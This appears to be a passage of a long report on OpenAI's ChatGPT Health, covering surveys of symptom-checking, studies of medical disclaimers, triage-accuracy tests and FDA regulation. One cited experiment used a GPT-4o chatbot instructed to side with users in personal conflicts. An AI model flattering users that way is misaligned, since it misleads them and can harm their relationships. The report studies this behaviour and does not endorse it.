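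OpenAI's report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), released days before the January announcement, uses the narrower word "healthcare". It says that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asks about healthcare each week, that more than 40 million people do so every day, and that the subject accounts for over 5% of all messages. The report also counts 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, a tiny fraction of the billions of healthcare messages worldwide. OpenAI can evidently sort messages by subject, but it gives no count of messages about symptoms.

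However, the first user story in the report is about symptoms. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, told ChatGPT that her mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. The chatbot warned that this could be a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and possibly a stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. Santoso was using ChatGPT to find out what might be wrong and how urgent it was, and OpenAI presented this as a success the same month it published the disclaimer.

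Only one of the usage figures concerns people who had ChatGPT Health. More than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the separate health space. Fierce Healthcare reported that, at the launch briefing, a member of OpenAI's health team instead said more than 70% of the testers were still having health conversations in the main chat, which is a share of people rather than conversations. Neither version shows what the conversations were about, and OpenAI's own example was someone planning meals around a food allergy. But the figure does show that users don't sort their questions by product. Most of the testers' health conversations took place outside the space that the disclaimer described in January.

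### How many people ask about symptoms

OpenAI has also surveyed people about their use of AI for health, using an AI-powered survey tool called Knit, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). The sample was 1,042 American adults who had used AI for healthcare in the previous three months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reported that 55% had checked or explored symptoms, 48% had looked for help with medical terms or instructions, and 44% had asked about treatment options. OpenAI also says that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in those three months. Independent surveys put the share at between a quarter and a third, so OpenAI's respondents may have been unusually keen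 on AI.

Three of those independent surveys asked about particular uses. Gallup ran one with the West Health Policy Center in late 2025, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports the results. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled adults in February and March. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* covers the most recent survey, from June. All three asked about AI tools or chatbots in general.

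| Survey | Dates and sample | Asked about symptoms | Asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor | Asked for help understanding results or medical information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup | 27 October to 22 December 2025; 5,660 US adults | 58% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | No figure | 44% of the same users |
| OpenAI | Published January 2026; 1,042 US adults who had used AI for healthcare | 55% of users | No figure | 48% of users |
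| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026; 1,343 US adults | 27% of all adults, including general information about conditions | 16% of all adults | 19% of all adults |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June 2026; 3,488 US adults | 25% of all adults | 15% of all adults | 20% of all adults |

Pew's wording is the closest to self-diagnosis. Pew Research Center (2026) asked chatbot users whether they ever use the tools "to figure out what's causing symptoms", and half of them, or a quarter of all adults, said yes. Because of the word "ever", someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it every week. KFF's category is broader and would include someone who had only read about a relative's diabetes. The margin of error for all adults is about two percentage points in Pew's survey and three in KFF's, so the two results agree well.

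The uses that OpenAI describes are common too. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults had used a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 20% to understand lab results. Pew also found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons it asked about, and nearly all of them gave several. Judging by these percentages, about half or more of the people who use a chatbot for lab results also use one to explain symptoms. A product designed to explain lab results will therefore have many users who already ask chatbots about symptoms.

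Most of these people probably use ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that in a January 2026 survey, 84% of American consumers who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Google's Gemini. If 84% of the people in Pew's survey who ask about symptoms also use ChatGPT, then at most about one in five American adults asks ChatGPT about symptoms, since people who use several chatbots may ask another one instead.

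It is unclear how far this carries over to ChatGPT Health. Connecting a medical record might lead people to ask more about their results and less about new symptoms, or it might persuade them that the chatbot has enough information to diagnose them. Before the launch, 13% of adults in KFF's poll said they had already entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool.

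In May 2026, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, according to another KFF poll (2026).

### Using a chatbot instead of a doctor

Asking a chatbot about a symptom is different from relying on its answer. In the West Health survey, 84% of recent users still saw a healthcare provider, but 14% said the AI's answer led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. West Health estimates that this represents about 14 million Americans, which is inconsistent with the 66 million users it reports, since 14% of them is about nine million.

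KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the past year, 21% of adults under 30 had asked a chatbot for health advice and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

Neither survey shows that anyone was harmed. Many people who ask about a cold or a sore knee do not need a doctor, and 19% of West Health's users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But people who stayed at home because of bad advice may not know it was bad. Whether 14% is worrying depends on how often the chatbot is wrong about urgency. The surveys also did not measure delay, which may be the more common problem. A person who waited three days and then saw a doctor would count as having followed up.

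Lawyers and doctors disagree more about what people would do without a chatbot than about these risks. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT*, Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says that consulting a chatbot is not equivalent to asking your doctor or getting a second opinion from a clinician. The physician Robert Wachter responds to this kind of worry in PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* by saying that the alternative is often nothing at all, though he also thinks there are times to skip the chatbot. In Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*, Peter Chang, who teaches radiology and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, called ChatGPT Health a "step in the right direction" but advised people to treat its answers as a starting point and perhaps not to do exactly what it says. Australian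 family doctors were also divided, Liotta (2026) reported for their professional college in *ChatGPT Health*.

Wachter's argument applies to a sizeable minority of users. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost as a major reason.

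But most users do not report such obstacles. In the same poll, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, who have less access to doctors.

OpenAI's figures on access are less impressive than they first appear. The company reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of the day's 24, so a large share would fall outside them even if clinic hours had no effect on use, although people are asleep for part of that time. OpenAI also reports more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. People there may value the chatbot highly, but they send a very small part of its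 health traffic.

Futurism called the disclaimer "ludicrously self-defeating" for a product that reads people's medical records. This is a little unfair, because there are good reasons to consult a record other than diagnosis, such as preparing for an appointment. The criticism is fairer when a user asks what abnormal results mean, because a useful answer is then hard to distinguish from a diagnosis.

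### Whether warnings change what people do

Van Kolfschooten doubts that the disclaimer protects anyone. "When a system feels personalized and has this aura of authority", she told Hart, medical disclaimers "will not necessarily challenge people's trust". By her reasoning, two of ChatGPT Health's selling points weaken the disclaimer. It answers from the user's own records, which makes it more personal than an ordinary chatbot, and OpenAI advertises the doctors who helped to develop it.

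People trust these tools more than the disclaimer would suggest. In KFF's March poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health cited as a major or minor reason that they felt the information was as reliable as what a healthcare provider would tell them. West Health's respondents were warier. A third trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Neither poll shows whether a disclaimer affected anyone's opinion, and finding that out would take an experiment.

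No published study appears to have tested the disclaimer on ChatGPT Health. Three studies from 2026 tested similar warnings, and the largest and best designed was not about medicine. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, analysed responses from 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict, such as excluding someone. Each discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Participants were randomly assigned to see no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

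- The first said only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But participants who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right as those who saw no label, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small effect on how convinced participants were.

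This supports van Kolfschooten's conclusion more than it supports her reasoning. An explicit warning did reduce trust, even in a personal conversation, but people still followed the chatbot's lead. It is uncertain whether the same would happen with medical advice. Someone with a strange rash mostly wants to know what it is, so they may be more willing to check the answer than someone in a quarrel who wants to hear that they are right. OpenAI's disclaimer also differs from the two banners that had some effect, because it describes what the product is for rather than a specific way the chatbot could mislead.

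The study closest to ChatGPT Health offers much weaker evidence. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's replies included a disclaimer. Depending on the reply, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% for the eight replies without one.

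The overlap suggests that disclaimers made little difference, but the design can't show this reliably because the replies also differed in subject, tone and accuracy, and everyone saw them in the same order. One reply told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", then added a disclaimer. Nearly 89% of participants would have sought a second opinion, but most of them also thought the advice was wrong, so the disclaimer may not have influenced them.

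Participants noticed the accuracy of the advice more than anything else. They trusted inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. But they still missed some errors. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, 36% thought the advice was accurate. A disclaimer would most need to reach users who can't spot that kind of mistake.

*The Transparency Trap*, a student paper by Todkar (2026), reports a third experiment, in which 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice, some with the notice "This is general information, not medical advice." The position and prominence of the notice made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, though, because people who had seen no notice rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as those who had. A few participants said a disclaimer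 made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more trustworthy. If that reaction is common, disclaimers could do some harm, but the sample is too small to tell.

In all three studies, the warning appeared next to the advice. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis appears in its announcement, help pages and terms, which a user may never read. The disclaimer is therefore likely to have less effect than the warnings in these experiments, unless the chatbot repeats it in its answers. Scientific American quoted Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, as saying that there is little research on what happens when people treat a chatbot as a health authority.

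### How often chatbots still give a warning

Researchers disagree widely about how often chatbots include a warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford and her colleagues, tested models from several years. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions for the 2022 model and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is an uncertain starting point because it comes from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

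Across all the years studied, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing and treating symptoms, but in only 5.2% of answers about test results, 4.8% about emergencies and 2.5% about drug safety. Help with test results is one of the main things OpenAI offers in ChatGPT Health. The research team warned that leaving disclaimers out "may mislead users into overestimating the reliability or authority" of the answers, according to Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

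Companies may also have a commercial reason to drop disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT and was not involved in the Stanford research, said removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. His comment is about the likely effect, not about anything a company has admitted.

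Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, got almost the opposite result. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o and three competing models. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams counted different things. Reis and colleagues included referrals, such as "make an appointment with your GP", as well as statements that the chatbot is not a doctor. They also chose only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them, and a referral is the natural reply to such questions.

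*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a study of questions about hip X-rays, counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini in 76.8% and Anthropic's Claude in 60%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the question. None of these studies tested ChatGPT Health, so they can't show how often its users see a warning today.

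For users, referrals probably matter more than disclaimers. A person with chest pain can act on "go to the emergency department now" but not on a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that users can act on, matched to the symptom and its risk. The models that Reis and colleagues tested already did this to some extent, giving more urgent referrals for more urgent complaints. But GPT-4o also told most people with minor complaints to see a professional, and users who get that advice every time may learn to ignore it.

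A chatbot can avoid this only by judging which complaints are serious. More precise judgments make its warnings more useful, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to maintain that the product takes no part in diagnosis.

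## How often its advice on urgency is wrong

A chatbot that tells people when to see a doctor has to separate serious complaints from minor ones, which is called triage. Its mistakes can be under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, or over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than necessary.

A product's error rate doesn't make it a medical device, because the definition depends on purpose. But errors do affect risk, and the FDA leaves symptom checklists alone because it considers them low risk. OpenAI's best arguments rely on the same tolerance. The disclaimer doesn't do much to lower the risk, because someone with a dangerous asthma attack who reads that she can wait until tomorrow may come to harm even if the chatbot never names a disease.

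### The January test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of the product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature Medicine* published on 23 February. Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York questioned ChatGPT Health through its website from 9 to 11 January, within days of its announcement, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini.

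The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results, pulse and blood pressure. They then varied four details in each of the 60 written cases, or vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient had heard something misleading (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether something like poor insurance stood in the way of care. This gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 responses in all.

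Three physicians on the team independently set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had one correct answer, and the table shows these. For the other half, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
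| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the urgency scale and badly at both ends. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told about two-thirds of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it never sent them to an emergency department. When two urgency levels were acceptable, it chose one of them 96% of the time.

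In borderline cases, the advice changed 13% of the time when friends or family made misleading remarks and 3% of the time when they didn't, but nearly all of the changed answers were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, although the numbers were too small to rule one out.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it advised going to the emergency department in all 128 responses. They think it recognises emergencies with a classic presentation but misses those in which the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

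### A missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis

All 64 emergency responses in the main test concerned just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when a person with diabetes has too little insulin to use blood sugar properly, so the body burns fat and produces acids called ketones. The patient becomes dehydrated, the blood turns acidic, and the condition can be fatal if untreated. Doctors usually give insulin and fluids in hospital, where they can also monitor the patient's potassium.

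The patient in the vignette was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty, urinating often and slightly sick, but alert and able to keep down sips of water. In the version with lab results, blood glucose was 320 mg/dL, ketones were high and the blood was slightly acidic. According to a supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, these results meet the American Diabetes Association's criteria for ketoacidosis.

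ChatGPT Health diagnosed the condition correctly, although OpenAI says the product isn't for diagnosis. Its advice about when to get help was dangerous. In one answer, it called the pattern "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", then noted that the patient was alert and not in obvious distress, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In another, it described normal potassium and kidney results as "reassuring".

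It made this mistake in 5 of the 16 responses that included lab results. In the 16 responses based on symptoms alone, it always sent the patient to the emergency department. This is a concern for a product that OpenAI promotes as a way to understand lab results, although 16 responses are too few to prove a pattern. Across all the cases with one correct answer, however, adding lab results and other findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78%, largely because it stopped the chatbot from sending people with minor complaints to a doctor.

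The asthma case accounted for the other 28 mistakes. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring.

### Messages for people in crisis

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a safeguard separate from the urgency scale, the "Help is available" banner that ChatGPT can show with a link to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. They wrote seven scenarios about patients with suicidal thoughts and collected 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of them (18%), according to the counts in their supplement.

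In one scenario, the patient had thought about a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal lab results, which had no bearing on the danger. The responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but a person in crisis may need someone to talk to immediately.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alert banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients who had identified a suicide method, 24% of responses to those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to a patient with only passive thoughts. All the banners in the 24% group came from one scenario. The safeguard was unreliable, but the evidence that it was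 more likely to appear for lower-risk patients is weak.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that products like ChatGPT Health "function as de facto triage tools" regardless of their disclaimers, and may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do.

### Whether the test caused the errors

The headline figure of 51.6% has two main weaknesses, both of which the journal's reviewers raised before publication. The first is the small number of emergencies. In the published peer reviews of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer pointed out that changing a patient's race or insurance hardly affected the answers, so the 960 tests were not really separate. The team acknowledged that the emergency sample was small but said the failures were unambiguous.

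The team had added the textbook emergencies in response to the same reviewer's concern. If those cases are included, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. This figure is rough because the team ran the additional cases on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may already have changed the model.

The other weakness is the way the team asked its questions. Each message told the chatbot to rely only on the information provided, explain itself in no more than 150 words and choose one of four letters. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question. A real user can write anything and reply to follow-up questions.

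This was OpenAI's main objection. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients add context, and that the company was still improving its safety before a wider launch. Gizmodo reported the spokesperson as saying that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism from reviewers. They acknowledged that the fixed format might suppress the hedged advice an open conversation would produce, but argued that performance in practice was unlikely to be better because real users give messier information.

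Researchers in Sydney ran two experiments to test how much the evaluation format mattered (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not ChatGPT Health itself.

The first experiment used 17 scenarios written for the study. Five models each received the same asthma case 25 times in an exam format, where they had to choose a letter, and 25 times as a natural message, which they could answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times in the exam format and 25 times with the natural message. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% with natural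 messages.

The second experiment was a closer replication and gave a different result. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, the 60 original vignettes without the variations in race, insurance and so on. They also had the cases rewritten as a patient might describe them, and a doctor checked the new versions. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes behind the 51.6% figure.

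| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, as in the original test | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 20.8% |

This time free answers looked worse, mainly because the models usually gave conditional advice, such as to be seen today but go to the emergency department if a ketone test is high. Two AI models had to convert each answer into one of the four letters, and they classed this kind of advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

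Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that the format, rather than the model's ability, caused the failures. They have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They now say that the format strongly affects the measured error rate, but that their experiments can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it is scored.

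Their work is good evidence that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It also casts some doubt on the asthma case, which accounted for most of the errors. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department. But this was one doctor's opinion, and three doctors had set the original standard.

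The ketoacidosis mistake is harder to dismiss, because nobody in the dispute suggests that a patient with those lab results could safely wait a day or two. All six models sent this patient to the emergency department every time, in every format. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used only the plainest version of the case, which ChatGPT Health also got right. Other models can fail on this condition too. In a smaller check of all 16 variations of the symptoms-only version, GPT-5.2 was right 16 times and Claude Opus 4.6 only 9 times.

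The findings on the crisis banner also survive, since the critique doesn't address them and the banner was never one of the four letters.

OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is reasonable, but a longer conversation can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, using simulated patients and models that included ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but withdrew their emergency advice later in the conversation, which a test that stops after one answer would miss.

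### Ordinary complaints

Emergencies are a small part of what people ask chatbots about. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) used 45 cases from people who had described their symptoms online to ask whether they needed care. The mix reflected how often each level of urgency occurs among such people, so only two cases were emergencies. The researchers gave every case ten times to each of 22 OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The models had to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent doctor's visit and self-care.

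The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better on average. The newest, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, made 217 mistakes in 450 answers, and 216 of them were over-triage, meaning it advised more urgent care than the case needed. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to establish how safe a model is.

These results agree with the January test more than they seem to. Both teams found that OpenAI's models send too many people with minor complaints to a doctor. Their results differ on emergencies, but both tested very few emergency cases. Over-triage is the safer error for the patient, though it costs money and fills appointments. It also weakens the claim that the product will spare people unnecessary visits.

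Kopka and colleagues also note that some older symptom checkers perform almost as well as medical professionals, while others do worse than chance. The FDA has tolerated this kind of software for years, so OpenAI can fairly object to a demand that its chatbot make no mistakes. But the FDA tolerates such software because it assumes the risk is low, and poor symptom checkers don't support that assumption either.

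### Why a good model can still fail its users

In all of these tests, the researchers or another computer program put the case to the chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when ordinary people do it. Between August and October 2024, the researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

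The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, one group each. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at judging urgency and were significantly worse at naming conditions.

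In a sample of 30 conversations with the chatbot, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of these. A doctor would have asked about the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

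Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

This is relevant to the conditional advice that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" may be good advice for someone who owns a test kit and knows what counts as high. A doctor would probably judge it safe, but someone who is frightened and unwell may remember only half of it.

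Users also cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to judge whether it is wrong. In the January test, ChatGPT Health gave its correct answers an average confidence of 79% and its wrong ones 76%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, and rated their confidence as high every time.

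ChatGPT Health might do better than the chatbots in the British study, because a connected record can supply a diagnosis or medicine the user forgets to mention. But an emergency usually depends on today's symptoms, which the record can't supply. The models in that study are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do any better.

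### Tests of newer models

OpenAI had replaced the model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested by the time it opened ChatGPT Health to American adults in July. The closest independent evidence on the newer models is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study by doctors in China. Between 1 and 15 July, they put 150 questions about breathing and the lungs to ChatGPT-5.5 through its ordinary website. The chatbot could answer freely, and two lung specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it.

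ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88% of the questions. It under-triaged 4.7% of all questions and 8% of the high-risk ones (4 of the 50 patients who needed immediate emergency care). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 16% of the high-risk questions, and xAI's Grok 4.1 22%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that none of the three should decide on its own whether a patient needs emergency care.

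Later that month, Ashley Alexander put OpenAI's figure for correct emergency advice at more than 99%. The two results come from different questions, so they could both be right. Xiao and colleagues chose a demanding set, with far more emergencies than chatbots are normally asked about. But the 4 misses out of 50 suggest the 99% figure doesn't hold for every kind of emergency.

| Study | What it tested | Who wrote the messages | Emergencies under-triaged |
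|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, 2024 | Members of the public | No separate figure |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health on GPT-5-mini, January 2026 | Doctors | 33 of 64; none of 128 in textbook cases |
| Kopka and colleagues | 22 OpenAI models up to GPT-5.2, January 2025 to January 2026 | People describing their own symptoms online | None, except 5 of 40 by GPT-5 |
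| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, second experiment | Six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 | Doctors, with AI rewrites | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, July 2026 | Patients and doctors | 4 of 50 |

The error rates in the table can't show whether the models have improved, because each team used different cases and scored them differently. None of the teams tested GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer GPT-6 models. Only Ramaswamy and colleagues used ChatGPT Health itself, and they typed the lab results into the message, so their test doesn't show how the chatbot handles a long medical record full of old and irrelevant entries.

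OpenAI has much more data, but it is testing its own product. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well in June as the company's leading models on HealthBench and similar tests.

A high overall score on HealthBench doesn't show how often a model misses emergencies. The scoring criteria also reward clear, complete and accurate answers, so a model can gain points across thousands of ordinary conversations and still fail in a few dangerous ones. The conversations are also constructed, and Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how real people would fare.

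OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 answers in total. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it missed fewer warning signs and fewer needed referrals. This is the company's most relevant result, because it compares the chatbot with a human alternative. But the physicians, like the chatbot, couldn't examine a patient, and the test measured other doctors' opinions of the answers, not what patients would do after reading them.

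OpenAI's remaining figure comes from actual use. Its automated monitors check health answers for possible factual problems, and in June the company said the share of answers with at least one had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the original share. The figure could also miss dangerous advice to wait until tomorrow, because such advice need not contain a factual error.

### What set scenarios cannot show

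*Nature Medicine*'s editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on how people use ChatGPT Health, but the team had none. One reviewer doubted that emergencies were a main use, because people in danger are more likely to call an ambulance. That is probably true of a stroke, but it is less clear for the illnesses that the chatbot assessed poorly. People may ask about an asthma attack because they don't know that it is an emergency.

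The rate of harm depends on more than how often the chatbot is wrong. It also depends on how many users are seriously ill when they ask, how many follow the advice, and how much a delay in care matters. Researchers know little about any of these factors. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

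It is even harder to find out what would have happened without the chatbot. Some people it wrongly tells to wait would have waited anyway, and some people go to hospital only because it told them to, as Ayrin Santoso's mother did in OpenAI's own example. Bean and colleagues' control group is the nearest thing to a comparison. It suggests that in 2024 people judged urgency about as well with a chatbot as with a search engine, but the participants were only imagining that they were ill.

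OpenAI is better placed than any outside researcher to investigate this. It has the conversations, and if users connect their medical records and keep them up to date, it may also be able to see whether someone ChatGPT Health advised to wait was in hospital two days later.

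## Whether the FDA could review a general chatbot, and what it has proposed

If ChatGPT Health were a medical device that needed clearance, OpenAI would have to give the FDA evidence that it works safely. It is unclear what evidence would show this, because the FDA reviews a device against a stated purpose and people use ChatGPT for almost anything.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review devices that use generative AI. Many of the paper's ideas would suit a health chatbot, but the FDA doesn't say there whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is a device. The agency has also cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients. That product does a narrow job under a clinician's supervision, so it was probably much easier to review than ChatGPT Health would be.

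### What makes ChatGPT hard to review

The Apple Watch's heart-rhythm app answers one narrow question, but ChatGPT Health accepts any question in any words and combines it with a medical record that differs for every user. MedTech Dive reported in September that the FDA acknowledges such products may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

The answers also vary, as they did for the patient with ketoacidosis in the January test, so a reviewer who sees one good answer learns little about the next.

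OpenAI changes its models faster than the FDA normally reviews devices. A maker seeking clearance must give the FDA 90 days' notice. OpenAI began replacing its July models in less time than that, so the first version could have been gone before the FDA finished reviewing it.

The same model also writes code, plans holidays and helps with homework, so a change that improves its coding could unintentionally make its medical answers worse. No general health chatbot has been through FDA review, so OpenAI would have no obvious predicate and would probably need De Novo classification.

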